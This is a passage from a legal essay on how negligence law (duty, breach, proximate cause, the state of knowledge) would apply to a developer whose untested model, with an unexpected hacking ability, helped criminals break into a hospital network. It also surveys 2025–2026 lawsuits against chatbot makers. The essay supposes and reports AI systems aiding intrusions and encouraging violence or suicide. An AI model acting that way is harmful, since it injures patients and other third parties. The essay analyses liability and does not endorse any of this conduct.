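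### Duty, and who decides what was foreseeable

In American courts, the judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, and the jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. If foreseeability is part of the duty question, a judge who finds the research on emergent abilities persuasive can end the case before a jury hears any expert testimony. Section 7 of the Third Restatement is meant to prevent this. Under that section, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care, and judges may make exceptions only for whole classes of cases, on grounds of principle or policy.

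The Iowa Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) shows the difference this makes. A couple took a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The judge ruled for the couple before trial, finding that the risk of the trampoline ending up on the road was not foreseeable. The Supreme Court adopted section 7, reversed the ruling and left foreseeability to the jury.

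Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds that the vast majority of states still consider foreseeability when deciding duty, although Arizona, Wisconsin, New Mexico and Kentucky do not. Abungu relies partly on Jonathan Cardi's 2011 survey of all American jurisdictions. Most courts in the survey looked at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and only a handful consistently asked about a general range of harm. A developer has a better chance of an early dismissal where the judge looks closely at the particulars.

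Patients are an obvious group to suffer when a hospital's computers stop working. In 2017 the WannaCry attack, which involved no language model, forced patients in parts of England to travel to more distant emergency departments. The patient in the hospital case is therefore easier to foresee than the plaintiff in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). In that case, a railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, and the explosion led to the injury of a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because she was outside the area of foreseeable danger.

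### Breach, and a small chance of a large loss

Under Section 3 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, the main factors in deciding whether someone was careless are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions against it. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that "foreseeable" rules out hindsight. The jury must use the likelihood as a reasonable person would have seen it, even if the real likelihood turned out to be higher.

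The defendant need not have foreseen the exact injury. Cardi gives an example, which Abungu repeats, of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless because they expose other people to the same dangers. Likewise, a developer that released an equally dangerous model without testing it, and was lucky, would have been as careless as the developer in the hospital case.

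Section 3 puts into words a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident without it, *P*, multiplied by the loss that would follow, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

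A small probability can therefore be enough if the loss is large, though how small depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose that a model able to break into hospital networks would cause an average of $50 million of harm if its developer released it without noticing this ability, and that safeguards costing $2 million would prevent half of that harm. The figures here and below are invented.

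| Precaution | Cost | Saving if the model has the ability | Worth taking if the chance of the ability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the break-in test, and add safeguards only if the model succeeds | $50,000 | $23 million | 0.2% |
| Add the safeguards without testing | $2 million | $25 million | 8% |
| Cancel the release | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |

The first row assumes that the test would reveal the ability. This is realistic even for the engineers' old test if the model succeeds often enough. At the 8 percent success rate in the earlier forecasting example, the model has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

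With these figures, a developer that skipped the test would have to argue that a reasonable engineer would have put the chance that the model had the ability below one in 500. Failures by three smaller models are too little evidence for a number that low. The same engineer could still reasonably have decided not to cancel the release.

The table also shows when the dispute about metrics matters for breach. If a better metric had raised the engineers' estimate from 2 to 20 percent, the answer would have changed only for the safeguards. The test was already worth running at 2 percent, and cancelling the release would still not have been worthwhile at 20 percent.

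Juries don't calculate this neatly, and nobody can put an exact price on a permanent injury. The formula can also leave out the harm that precautions do to other people. For example, safeguards that block hacking requests could hamper the staff who defend hospital networks. According to Perry (2024), judges have rarely been willing to consider such harm, even though the predominant view is that the formula exists to encourage efficient conduct. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless prefers negligence to the alternatives as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders.

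English law also weighs a risk against the difficulty of removing it. The leading example comes from a 1951 fire in Sydney Harbour that led to two lawsuits with opposite results. The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* had carelessly spilled furnace oil into the water. Welding at a nearby wharf eventually set the oil alight, and the fire damaged the wharf and two other ships.

The wharf's owners sued first, and the trial judge found that the company operating the *Wagon Mound* could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia, therefore rejected their negligence claim in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). When the owners of the damaged ships sued, another judge heard different evidence and found that there had been a very small but foreseeable risk of fire. In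 the Privy Council's decision on that claim, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), Lord Reid wrote that a reasonable person would neglect such a risk only for a valid reason, for instance that removing it would be very expensive. Keeping the oil on board would have cost nothing, so the shipowners won.

The chemistry of furnace oil was the same in both cases, but the wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own welders had kept working beside the oil, and if the owners had been careless too, they would have lost under the local law of the time. A finding that nobody could have foreseen an AI ability would likewise depend on the evidence in that case, and a later patient with better experts might get a different result.

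Lord Reid's reasoning supports running a cheap test much more strongly than it supports keeping a model off the market, because releasing a model has benefits, whereas spilling oil has none.

### Proximate cause, and the kind of harm

A careless developer is not liable for every harm that follows. The final wording of section 29 of the Restatement limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (Garmisa, 2021). In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because the risk that made it careless to hand over the gun was that the child might shoot someone. As Zipursky notes, anyone could foresee a child dropping a gun, so section 29 can exclude harm that a simple foreseeability test would include.

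To apply section 29 to the hospital case, a court would first identify the risk that made it careless to release the model without the test. The risk was that the model might help someone break into a network, lock its records and disrupt whatever depended on them. The patient's injury falls within that risk. It would fall outside if the developer's only mistake had been to skip a test of whether the model invents false accusations about real people.

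English courts ask whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the kind of damage that occurred. This test comes from the 1961 *Wagon Mound* decision, which rejected an older rule that a careless person must pay for all direct consequences, foreseeable or not. In that case, spilled oil clogged a wharf's slipways and later caught fire. The Privy Council held that liability for the clogging could not create liability for the fire, which the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. By this reasoning, a developer that should have expected its model to write spam is not automatically liable when the model breaks into a hospital's computers.

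Two cases from 1963 show how hard it can be to say what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps, during a tea break. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded, a flame shot up some 30 feet, and the boy suffered severe burns. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still found for the boy, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a lamp might burn himself. Lord Reid described the lamp as a known source of danger that had behaved unpredictably.

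In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten chemicals at 800 degrees Celsius. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned another worker nearby. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years, and nobody had realised that great heat would make the material give off water, which turned to steam. The injured man argued that everyone knew a falling object could splash the liquid, and that this was just a bigger splash. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that an eruption was a different kind of accident.

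A developer sued by a patient will compare a new ability to the cover in Doughty v Turner, which fell into hot liquid and caused an eruption through a chemical reaction no one could have foreseen. The defendant in that case was not liable. The patient will compare the model to the paraffin lamp in Hughes v Lord Advocate, where the defendant was liable because burns from the lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion that caused them was not. Hughes seems the better comparison once people know that models of this type can help with hacking, because the only surprise is then how much of the work this model could do.

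But the patient needs evidence that hacking in particular was a foreseeable danger. It is not enough to argue that larger models sometimes gain unexpected abilities, so a developer should answer for any ability that appears. The trial judge in *Doughty* had reasoned from a similarly general risk. Some substances were known to explode in great heat, so he thought the factory should have taken every precaution to keep anything that might explode out of the bath. Lord Justice Diplock replied that this would make the factory liable for every explosion, however careful it had been.

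In other respects the developer's position is weaker than the factory's. The factory had bought the cover from a reputable manufacturer, and the trade had used such covers safely for 20 years. The developer made the model itself, the model had no history of use, and the engineers already had a test for this ability. Zipursky notes that under the Restatement, reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is.

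American courts generally ask a similar question to English courts, but Abungu warns that a claim may fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer therefore has more room to argue about how the harm happened in some American courts than under *Hughes*.

### One break-in, described in three ways

Whether the event was foreseeable depends largely on how the court describes it. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to focus on the particular chain of events. A court could accurately describe the hospital break-in as a cyberattack aided by the model, as an intrusion in which the model did all the technical work unaided, or as the use of one exploit chain, a specific series of flaws and commands.

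| Description | What a reasonable developer had to foresee | Does the dispute about metrics matter? |
|---|---|---|
| "A cyberattack aided by the model" | The model would make some part of an attack easier. | Very little |
| "An unaided intrusion" | The model would complete a whole break-in for someone without the skill to do it. | A great deal |
| "This exploit chain" | The model would find this flaw on this server and use it in this way. | No |

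Under the first description, a partial ability is enough, since a skilled criminal can do the rest. The patient would hardly need the research on metrics, because there is other evidence that attacks of this sort were foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI experts have warned of serious misuse and many leading companies acknowledge the possibility.

The 150 failures help the developer most under the second description. The developer can say that no earlier model had ever completed a break-in, and the patient has to show that a pass-or-fail test with so few attempts was a poor way to look for the ability. Under the third description, the dispute over the test is irrelevant. Even a perfect forecast of the model's success rate would not have told the engineers which flaw the model would use, and *Hughes* did not require the workmen to foresee anything so specific.

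The first description seems right for proximate cause. The records are just as inaccessible and the treatment is just as late whether a skilled criminal did half the work or none of it. The developer could reply by citing *Doughty*, where Lord Justice Diplock observed that a splash endangered only people within about a foot of the bath, while an eruption endangered people over a wide area. By analogy, anybody could do harm with a model that works alone, but only fairly few people could do harm with one that merely assists skilled attackers. But skilled criminals were already attacking hospitals, so this patient was at risk from both sorts of model.

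Even if the patient won this argument, the jury would still have to decide how likely the harm was and which precautions were worth taking. A broad description can make breach harder to prove, because a vague risk does not point to any particular precaution. If the patient says that the developer should have tested for unaided break-ins, the patient is relying on the second description and faces the dispute about metrics again. The table of costs suggests that the patient could still win that argument, since a small chance of an unaided intrusion was enough to justify the test.

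There is no settled rule about how general the description should be. *Foreseeability Conventions* argues that foreseeability has no determinate meaning in the abstract, and that lawyers, judges and juries rely on shared conventions about how to describe familiar types of case. They have had little chance to develop one for general-purpose models, because there are so few decisions about them. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, notes that the Restatement leaves the matter to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

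Several scholars think the harm a developer must foresee should be described in general terms. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil argues that at the proximate cause stage, courts should hold developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even when the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law needs only limited changes, and that a developer can be liable if a reasonable developer would have foreseen the category of harm. Lior thinks misuse should fit easily into existing law. She wants foreseeability judged at a high level of generality when an AI system pursues the wrong goal, because otherwise companies could always say they had not foreseen the particular failure.

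If the risk is defined as an AI system somehow hurting someone, every injury is foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement no longer excludes anything. Weil and Herbosch avoid this problem only if courts define the categories of risk reasonably narrowly. "Criminals use the model to get into computer networks" seems narrow enough, because a developer can work out from it what to test.

van der Merwe and colleagues are less sure what courts will do. They describe foreseeability as a rather pliable concept, and say that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair or undesirable. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. A judge who worried about the effect of lawsuits on AI companies could do the same, whatever the scientific evidence.

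### What the developer should have known, and when

Under the Restatement passage that the Iowa Supreme Court adopted, jurors assess the foreseeable risk as of the time of the alleged negligence. In the hospital case there may be several such times, including the day the engineers decided not to repeat the test and the day of the release. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, the patient could also point to the weeks after the release, when the developer could have withdrawn it. A warning published during those weeks would be relevant only to the failure to withdraw the model.

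The best-known English case on timing is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). In 1947 two patients at a hospital were paralysed after spinal injections. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Nobody in the profession recognised this danger until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal found no negligence, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at a 1947 accident through 1954 spectacles. He added that a hospital that continued the practice after the warning would not have the same excuse.

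But a developer cannot rely on its ignorance of what experts knew. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against companies whose asbestos products had killed an insulation worker. The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant keeping up with scientific discoveries and testing their products. The case concerned a failure to warn under Texas product liability law, so it applies to negligence only by analogy. The analogy is strong for a company that employs some of the leading experts in its field.

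*Roe* is less helpful when experts disagree, because nobody in that case seems to have disputed the textbook's warning. A reasonable developer has to act sensibly while a scientific dispute is unresolved, and what is sensible depends on the date. It does not have to guess which side will turn out to be right.

Suppose the developer released its model at the end of 2022. An expert would have known Wei and colleagues' warning that risks could emerge with scale, as abilities do. The main papers on metrics and very low success rates did not exist yet, and models were still poor at hacking. An expert could reasonably have thought an unaided break-in very unlikely. The patient's case on breach would therefore be at its weakest. The patient would do better to argue that the model was likely to help criminals in simpler ways, if such help had contributed to the attack.

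By the end of 2023, an expert would have known about Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, Hu and colleagues' repeated sampling and OpenAI's forecast of one of GPT-4's scores. That expert would have found it hard to argue that 150 failures on a pass-or-fail test showed that a model lacked an ability. Scientists still disagreed about why the scores jumped, but neither side had shown that a larger model would be safe because smaller ones had failed. The engineers therefore did not need to settle the dispute to see that they should repeat the test.

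Industry practice soon strengthened the patient's case. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues reported that several companies had started taking precautions such as testing for dangerous capabilities. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following those practices is weaker evidence of reasonable care because, as Abungu notes, a whole industry's usual practice can fall short of it.

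In the autumn of 2026, a leading developer could not plausibly call an unaided intrusion unforeseeable. AISI had publicly reported complete network takeovers, and Anthropic had publicly stated, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, that models could outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer could argue only that its own model was too weak to do this. A small company whose models were years behind might succeed with that argument, but most others would need up-to-date test results, and the hospital developer had none.

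Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating risks, since a company that never runs a test has no damaging results for a plaintiff to find. Holding developers to what they should have known removes only part of this advantage, because the plaintiff still has to persuade the jury that a test would have revealed the ability.

In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were careful. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer could then escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the model went on the market or while it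 was still under the developer's control. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar defence in the 1985 directive referred to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. So if repeating the old break-in test would have revealed the problem, the defence should fail, even if a jury would have excused the engineers for not repeating it. The new directive covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. States can keep existing exceptions to the defence and add new ones for particular types of product, so it may differ from country to country. Finland and Luxembourg, for example, excluded the defence altogether under the old directive.

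## Does the research help the plaintiff or the defendant?

Each party can draw an argument from the research, whichever side of the scientific dispute is right. The table lists the four arguments as they would apply to the hospital case.

| | The developer's argument | The patient's argument |
|---|---|---|
| The jumps are real | The earlier models gave no sign of the ability, so nobody could have foreseen it. | Experts knew that abilities could appear without warning, so a careful company would have tested each new model and released it in stages. |
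| The jumps come from the metric | A smooth score rose a little with each model and never showed that a break-in was close. | The trend was there in the developer's own models, and its engineers chose a score that hid it. |

### If the jumps are real

The developer's best evidence comes from experiments in which performance stayed flat even under a continuous metric. When Du and colleagues rescored two exams with partial credit, the models showed no real progress until their loss had fallen to about 2.2. The developer can argue that hacking works the same way, so a better test of its three earlier models would also have shown no progress, and the engineers missed no warning by using a pass-or-fail score.

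The patient can reply that hacking does not seem to work like a multiple-choice exam, since the models in AISI's simulated networks got partway through long before they could finish. The argument also undermines the developer's own record, because if abilities can arrive without warning, 150 failures by smaller models are almost no evidence of what a larger one can do. An engineer could at least have tried to extrapolate from the earlier results if she thought that abilities improve smoothly, but if she believed in jumps, she could find out what the new model could do only by testing it.

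The patient can also roughly estimate how likely the model was to have the break-in ability. Wei's list of emergent abilities includes 67 of the roughly 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, so the ability to do about three in ten of the tasks had at some point seemed to appear suddenly. That rate is far too high for one ability in one new model, because the list covers several model families and counts anything clearly better than random guessing. But even a hundredth of that rate is 0.3 percent, and under the invented costs in the last section, the break-in test was worth running if the chance of the ability was above 0.2 percent.

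The developer will object that the same reasoning applies to every dangerous thing a model might learn to do. If there are 1,000 of those and each test costs $50,000, testing for all of them costs $50 million, which is more than the cost of cancelling the release. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that any liability regime for the most advanced AI would probably amount to strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. It imagines a world in which humans have no higher intelligence until somebody finds a spring that provides it, and asks whether the finder should be held responsible for everything that anyone then does with their intelligence. It adds that the law largely protects providers of other platform technologies from lawsuits over misuse.

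This is a good objection to a rule that would make developers liable for every surprise. It is weaker against this patient's claim, which concerns a single test that the engineers had already built and used three times. Negligence and strict liability would still differ, because a developer that had repeated the test properly and found nothing would have a strong defence under the first and none under the second.

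Rane's *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) makes a more ambitious argument for the patient, based on a Mississippi case from 1949. A young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with petrol in a room where a gas heater was burning. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the explosion killed him. His employer was liable even though nobody could have foreseen the rat. Similarly, Rane argues, if people know that AI models of a certain kind behave erratically, then erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, whatever form the disaster takes.

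But petrol vapour near a flame creates a particular danger, and anyone could have turned off the heater. Someone who says "the model may surprise us" has not identified a particular danger or a precaution against it, and Lord Justice Diplock made the same complaint about a similar argument in *Doughty*. Rane's argument also applies better to a finished model that does something strange than to a new model that turns out to be more capable than expected. The patient would do better to argue that hacking was the foreseeable danger, like the petrol vapour, and that the sudden improvement was only the unexpected way it came about, like the rat.

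Staged release is probably the patient's best answer to a real jump, because nobody has to predict the jump. The developer first gives the model to a small group, such as security companies, and widens access if they find nothing alarming. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, so the idea was not new in 2022. If a model breaks into a practice network in 8 percent of attempts, outside testers who make 100 attempts are almost certain to see it succeed at least once.

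The developer can reply that early users find only the abilities they look for. A group of trusted customers who used the model to draft reports would never have tried to break into a network. Delay also keeps the model from people who would benefit from it. And for a model that anyone can download, the staged release has to come before publication, because the developer can't take back the copies.

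### If the jumps come from the metric

The patient can start with the developer's own files. If the company kept records of the 150 attempts, an expert can rescore them with partial credit, much as Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers. Suppose the expert finds that the three models completed an average of 2, 5 and 9 steps out of 20. The patient can then show that performance was rising in the engineers' own tests, and that the engineers could have found this trend just by reading the records.

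The developer's best reply is that an expert who already knows the outcome can search for a score that rises across the three models. Suppose the models were equally bad at hacking. A score determined only by luck would still put them in rising order one time in six, so an expert who tried 20 unrelated scores would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one that rises. Scores taken from the same records would overlap, which would lower the true chance, but the problem would remain. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same complaint about people who search thousands of benchmark curves for jumps. The patient can largely avoid this problem by using a score that professional testers had already adopted before the release.

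Developers' public statements are also evidence. As Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In June 2026 it reported that one of its models had reached that point. A leading company therefore publicly anticipated a dangerous ability 16 months before reporting it, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that such abilities can't be foreseen at all. But the developer can also use this evidence, because a warning given 16 months ahead does not identify which release will be dangerous.

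The developer can add that if a partial score rises with every new model, it also rises before harmless releases. Suppose it rises for ten generations and only the tenth model can break into a hospital's computer systems. The first nine increases were false alarms, and the tenth looked no different. An engineer who treated every increase as an emergency would never release anything.

Whether this is a good defence depends on which precaution the developer failed to take. Using the last section's figures, ten break-in tests would cost $500,000 in total, and the one that caught the dangerous model would save $23 million, so a warning that is wrong nine times out of ten is easily good enough to justify a test. Cancelling all ten releases, however, would cost $400 million to prevent $50 million of harm, so the developer is right that a gently rising score was no reason to keep its models off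 the market.

### Can a party argue both?

US federal court rules allow a defendant to plead inconsistent defences. The developer can therefore argue that the ability appeared suddenly or, alternatively, that it grew too smoothly to cause alarm. An expert witness would find it awkward to say both, because the first account implies that the earlier models had little or no ability to break into networks, while the second implies that they had some and it was growing. The records of the 150 attempts might show which account is closer to the truth.

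A real jump in ability would mean that the old results were a poor guide to the new model, and a smooth improvement would mean that the old results left out the most useful information. Either way, the engineers should have repeated the test, so the research favours the patient on that question even if the jury never decides which scientists are right.

The research starts to favor the developer when the patient argues for more expensive precautions, because neither side of the dispute has produced a probability of hacking that an expert could present directly to a jury.

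### Schaeffer's remark to Stanford

A patient's lawyer will soon find the Stanford HAI article of May 2023, whose last section is headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Schaeffer says in that section that AGI could still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

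The 2023 paper supports this only in part. Its rising partial scores suggest that there may be visible signs of an ability before it arrives, but the paper contains no forecasts, so it does not show anyone recognizing those signs in advance. It also did not study anything like AGI, which has no answer key and therefore no obvious way to give partial credit.

The article also makes forecasting sound easier than it is. It describes the improvement under most metrics as "continuous, linear growth", which anyone could predict by extending a straight line. Under the paper's own scaling law, though, the improvement follows a curve. The writer may have been thinking of linear metrics, which add up a model's errors instead of multiplying its chances of success.

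Schaeffer's later work hurts the patient's case even more. In the title of his 2024 study of forecasting, he asks why predicting the abilities of leading models has "remained elusive". The developer's lawyer would certainly put that title to any expert who relied on the Stanford remark.

The developer might even quote the article's suggestion that the paper lets readers put the fear of unpredictable abilities "to bed", and its conclusion that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto AGI by accident. A company that released a model that summer could say that researchers at a leading university had told it not to expect surprises. The patient would reply that the reassurance applied only to people who were watching a suitable measure, which these engineers were not doing. A court should probably give the remark little weight for either side, because it is an interview comment that goes further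 than the research behind it and addresses a much larger question than whether one model could break into a network.

### What legal writers take from the science

In an article on injuries caused by autonomous AI agents, Abungu treats sudden abilities as an established fact. Citing Wei and colleagues, he writes that the capabilities of larger models often "appear suddenly and unpredictably", and he does not mention the 2023 reply. A defence lawyer could quote him to argue that an injury was unforeseeable, even though his article aims to make it easier for injured people to sue.

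Abungu argues that unpredictability should not excuse developers, because it results from their own design choices. He draws on Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, who point out that engineers simplify a problem by deciding what to leave out of it. Someone who designs a coffee machine, for example, ignores where the beans and water come from. A developer that trains a transformer makes a similar choice when it sets a mathematical goal and lets the training process find the rules. With reinforcement learning, it specifies a reward and leaves the strategy to the model. Developers could have used more transparent designs, such as decision trees, but preferred accuracy, so he thinks they should not be able to use the resulting opacity as a defence.

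Abungu considers the objection that emergent behaviour is an intrinsic property of these systems and not something developers choose. He finds it persuasive but incomplete, because building such a complex system is itself a choice, and more thoughtful choices could make it more predictable. This reply is rather weak for emergent abilities. No decision tree can write computer programs on request, so the alternative to a transformer may be no comparable product. Abungu's argument then shows that the developer knowingly took a risk, but not that the developer could have foreseen hacking.

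The 2023 reply would have given him a better example. The engineers in the hospital case chose a pass-or-fail score and fifty attempts per model. Both choices made the ability harder to predict without affecting the model's accuracy. The engineers could have changed the score with very little effort.

Abungu would change the law mainly at the duty stage. In states where judges look closely at the particular injury, he wants them to treat a broad category of harm as foreseeable, namely any personal injury that results from the misuse or malfunction of a developer's agent, or from its acting against human intentions. In his main example, an agent that schedules operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says the mistake came from an emergent interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which nobody could have anticipated.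 That argument could end the case before trial under the present law in some states, but a jury would hear it under Abungu's rule.

The patient in the break-in case would benefit in the same way if the model could carry out long tasks by itself. But Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause unchanged, so the jury would decide the dispute about metrics instead of the judge.

The scholars Esper and Keating object to negligence liability for unforeseeable harm because people can't take care against harm they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that his rule keeps foreseeability at the later stages and may still encourage general precautions. The hospital case suggests a simpler answer, which is that engineers who can't predict whether a model will have an ability can still look for it once the model exists.

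He also points out that American courts have sometimes moved the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct left the plaintiff without evidence. One of his examples is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw what happened, partly because there was no lifeguard. The patient could argue that the missing test is like the missing lifeguard. The comparison is imperfect because an expert can usually still run the old test on the released model, if the developer has kept a copy. The result would show whether the test would have revealed the ability, but not what the engineers should have expected beforehand.

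Kolt (2024) does cite the 2023 reply in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. He writes that many new abilities have come as a surprise and that progress in AI is erratic. In a footnote, he cites Wei and colleagues as support, then lists Schaeffer and colleagues after "But see", which American lawyers use to mark a source that disagrees. He does not discuss the disagreement in the passage.

A "black swan", a term Kolt takes from the writer Nassim Taleb, is an event with extreme consequences that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. The developer would welcome that label because it warns against judging by hindsight. But Kolt is writing about regulation, not negligence, and he wants governments to prepare for large harms precisely because they are hard to predict. He also observes that people see only the abilities they test for, so a model may have others that nobody has noticed. This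 helps the patient, because it means a developer with no test results has no evidence that its model is safe.

### Who had a reason to look?

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane asks who could have foreseen the harm. Ordinary users can't be expected to, because they judge a system partly by how human it sounds, and a fluent system may still behave in ways no person would. Rane mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude stocked a vending machine with tungsten cubes. Developers have the staff, computing power and access to find out what a model is likely to do. The paradox is that they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or share what they learn.

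Ramakrishnan warned that developers have an incentive to avoid testing, and the dispute about metrics strengthens that incentive. A developer that measured partial progress and saw it rise would have produced the plaintiff's strongest evidence, while one that ran no tests could call experts to testify that abilities sometimes appear without warning.

Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour, but would let developers rebut that presumption through openness. They could publish full analyses of how a model behaves, have independent testers examine it on a representative sample of its real uses, and release the data and code so that others could check the results. Developers would then be worse off if they had not studied how their models behave.

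This would improve the incentives, but parts of it are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Nobody can list everything that millions of people will do with such a model, let alone take a representative sample. A full public account of how a model breaks into networks would also help criminals. Confidential tests by an outside body would avoid that danger but sacrifice some of the openness that Rane wants.

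### Reaching a jury on the model's behaviour alone

Ramakrishnan proposes a way for some plaintiffs to avoid much of this argument. Normally a plaintiff has to produce evidence that the developer was careless before a jury can decide the matter. Under his "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, the plaintiff would only have to show that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. The jury could then infer carelessness without hearing an expert on how the developer trained or tested the model.

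He expects that most plaintiffs in such extreme cases could find evidence of carelessness anyway. But he worries that searching for it is expensive and uncertain, which lowers the value of settlements and may stop some people from suing. A trial about emergent abilities would be a good example, since each side would need experts on scaling, metrics and hacking.

The hospital break-in may not count as a malfunction, because the model did what its user asked. Ramakrishnan suggests several definitions of malfunction. Under one, the test is whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, and breaking into a hospital's network plainly would be. Under another, the test is whether the model violated society's clear expectations of safety, which also seems to help the patient. A third compares the behaviour with what the developer specifically intended. If the developer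 had trained the model to refuse such requests and it complied anyway, that would look like a malfunction. If the developer had never considered the matter, the patient would have to argue that this failure was careless, which would revive the dispute about foreseeability.

Even if the doctrine applied, it would allow the jury to find for the patient but not require it to. The developer could still call its own experts to say that nobody could have foreseen the ability. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The difference matters most when the science is unsettled, because a jury that found both sides' experts equally convincing would have to decide for the developer under the ordinary rule and for the patient under the stronger version.

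### The court record in December 2026

Lawsuits against AI companies are now common, but the best-known ones concern other questions. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss her claim. The company says that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow of a man who died in the attack has argued that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, has also sued (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

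OpenAI's foreseeability argument concerns a user's intentions, whereas the hospital developer says it did not know what its own model could do.

Similar lawsuits followed the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI denies that it had the kind of duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times.

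One allegation in these cases is slightly more relevant to the research. The plaintiffs say updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The parties therefore disagree about how a newer model differed from an older one, but their dispute is about what content ChatGPT would produce, not about an ability that its predecessors lacked.

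As reported, none of these arguments relies on the research on emergent abilities. That is not surprising, because the companies could hardly claim not to know that a chatbot can hold a conversation or describe violence. The same is true of several earlier lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists, in which families blame chatbots for suicides and a killing. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss one of the first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so it will not produce a verdict on what the company should have foreseen.

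According to Ramakrishnan, a California statute prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model broke into the hospital by itself. The developer could probably still argue that nobody could have known the model had this ability, because that argument is about the developer's knowledge.

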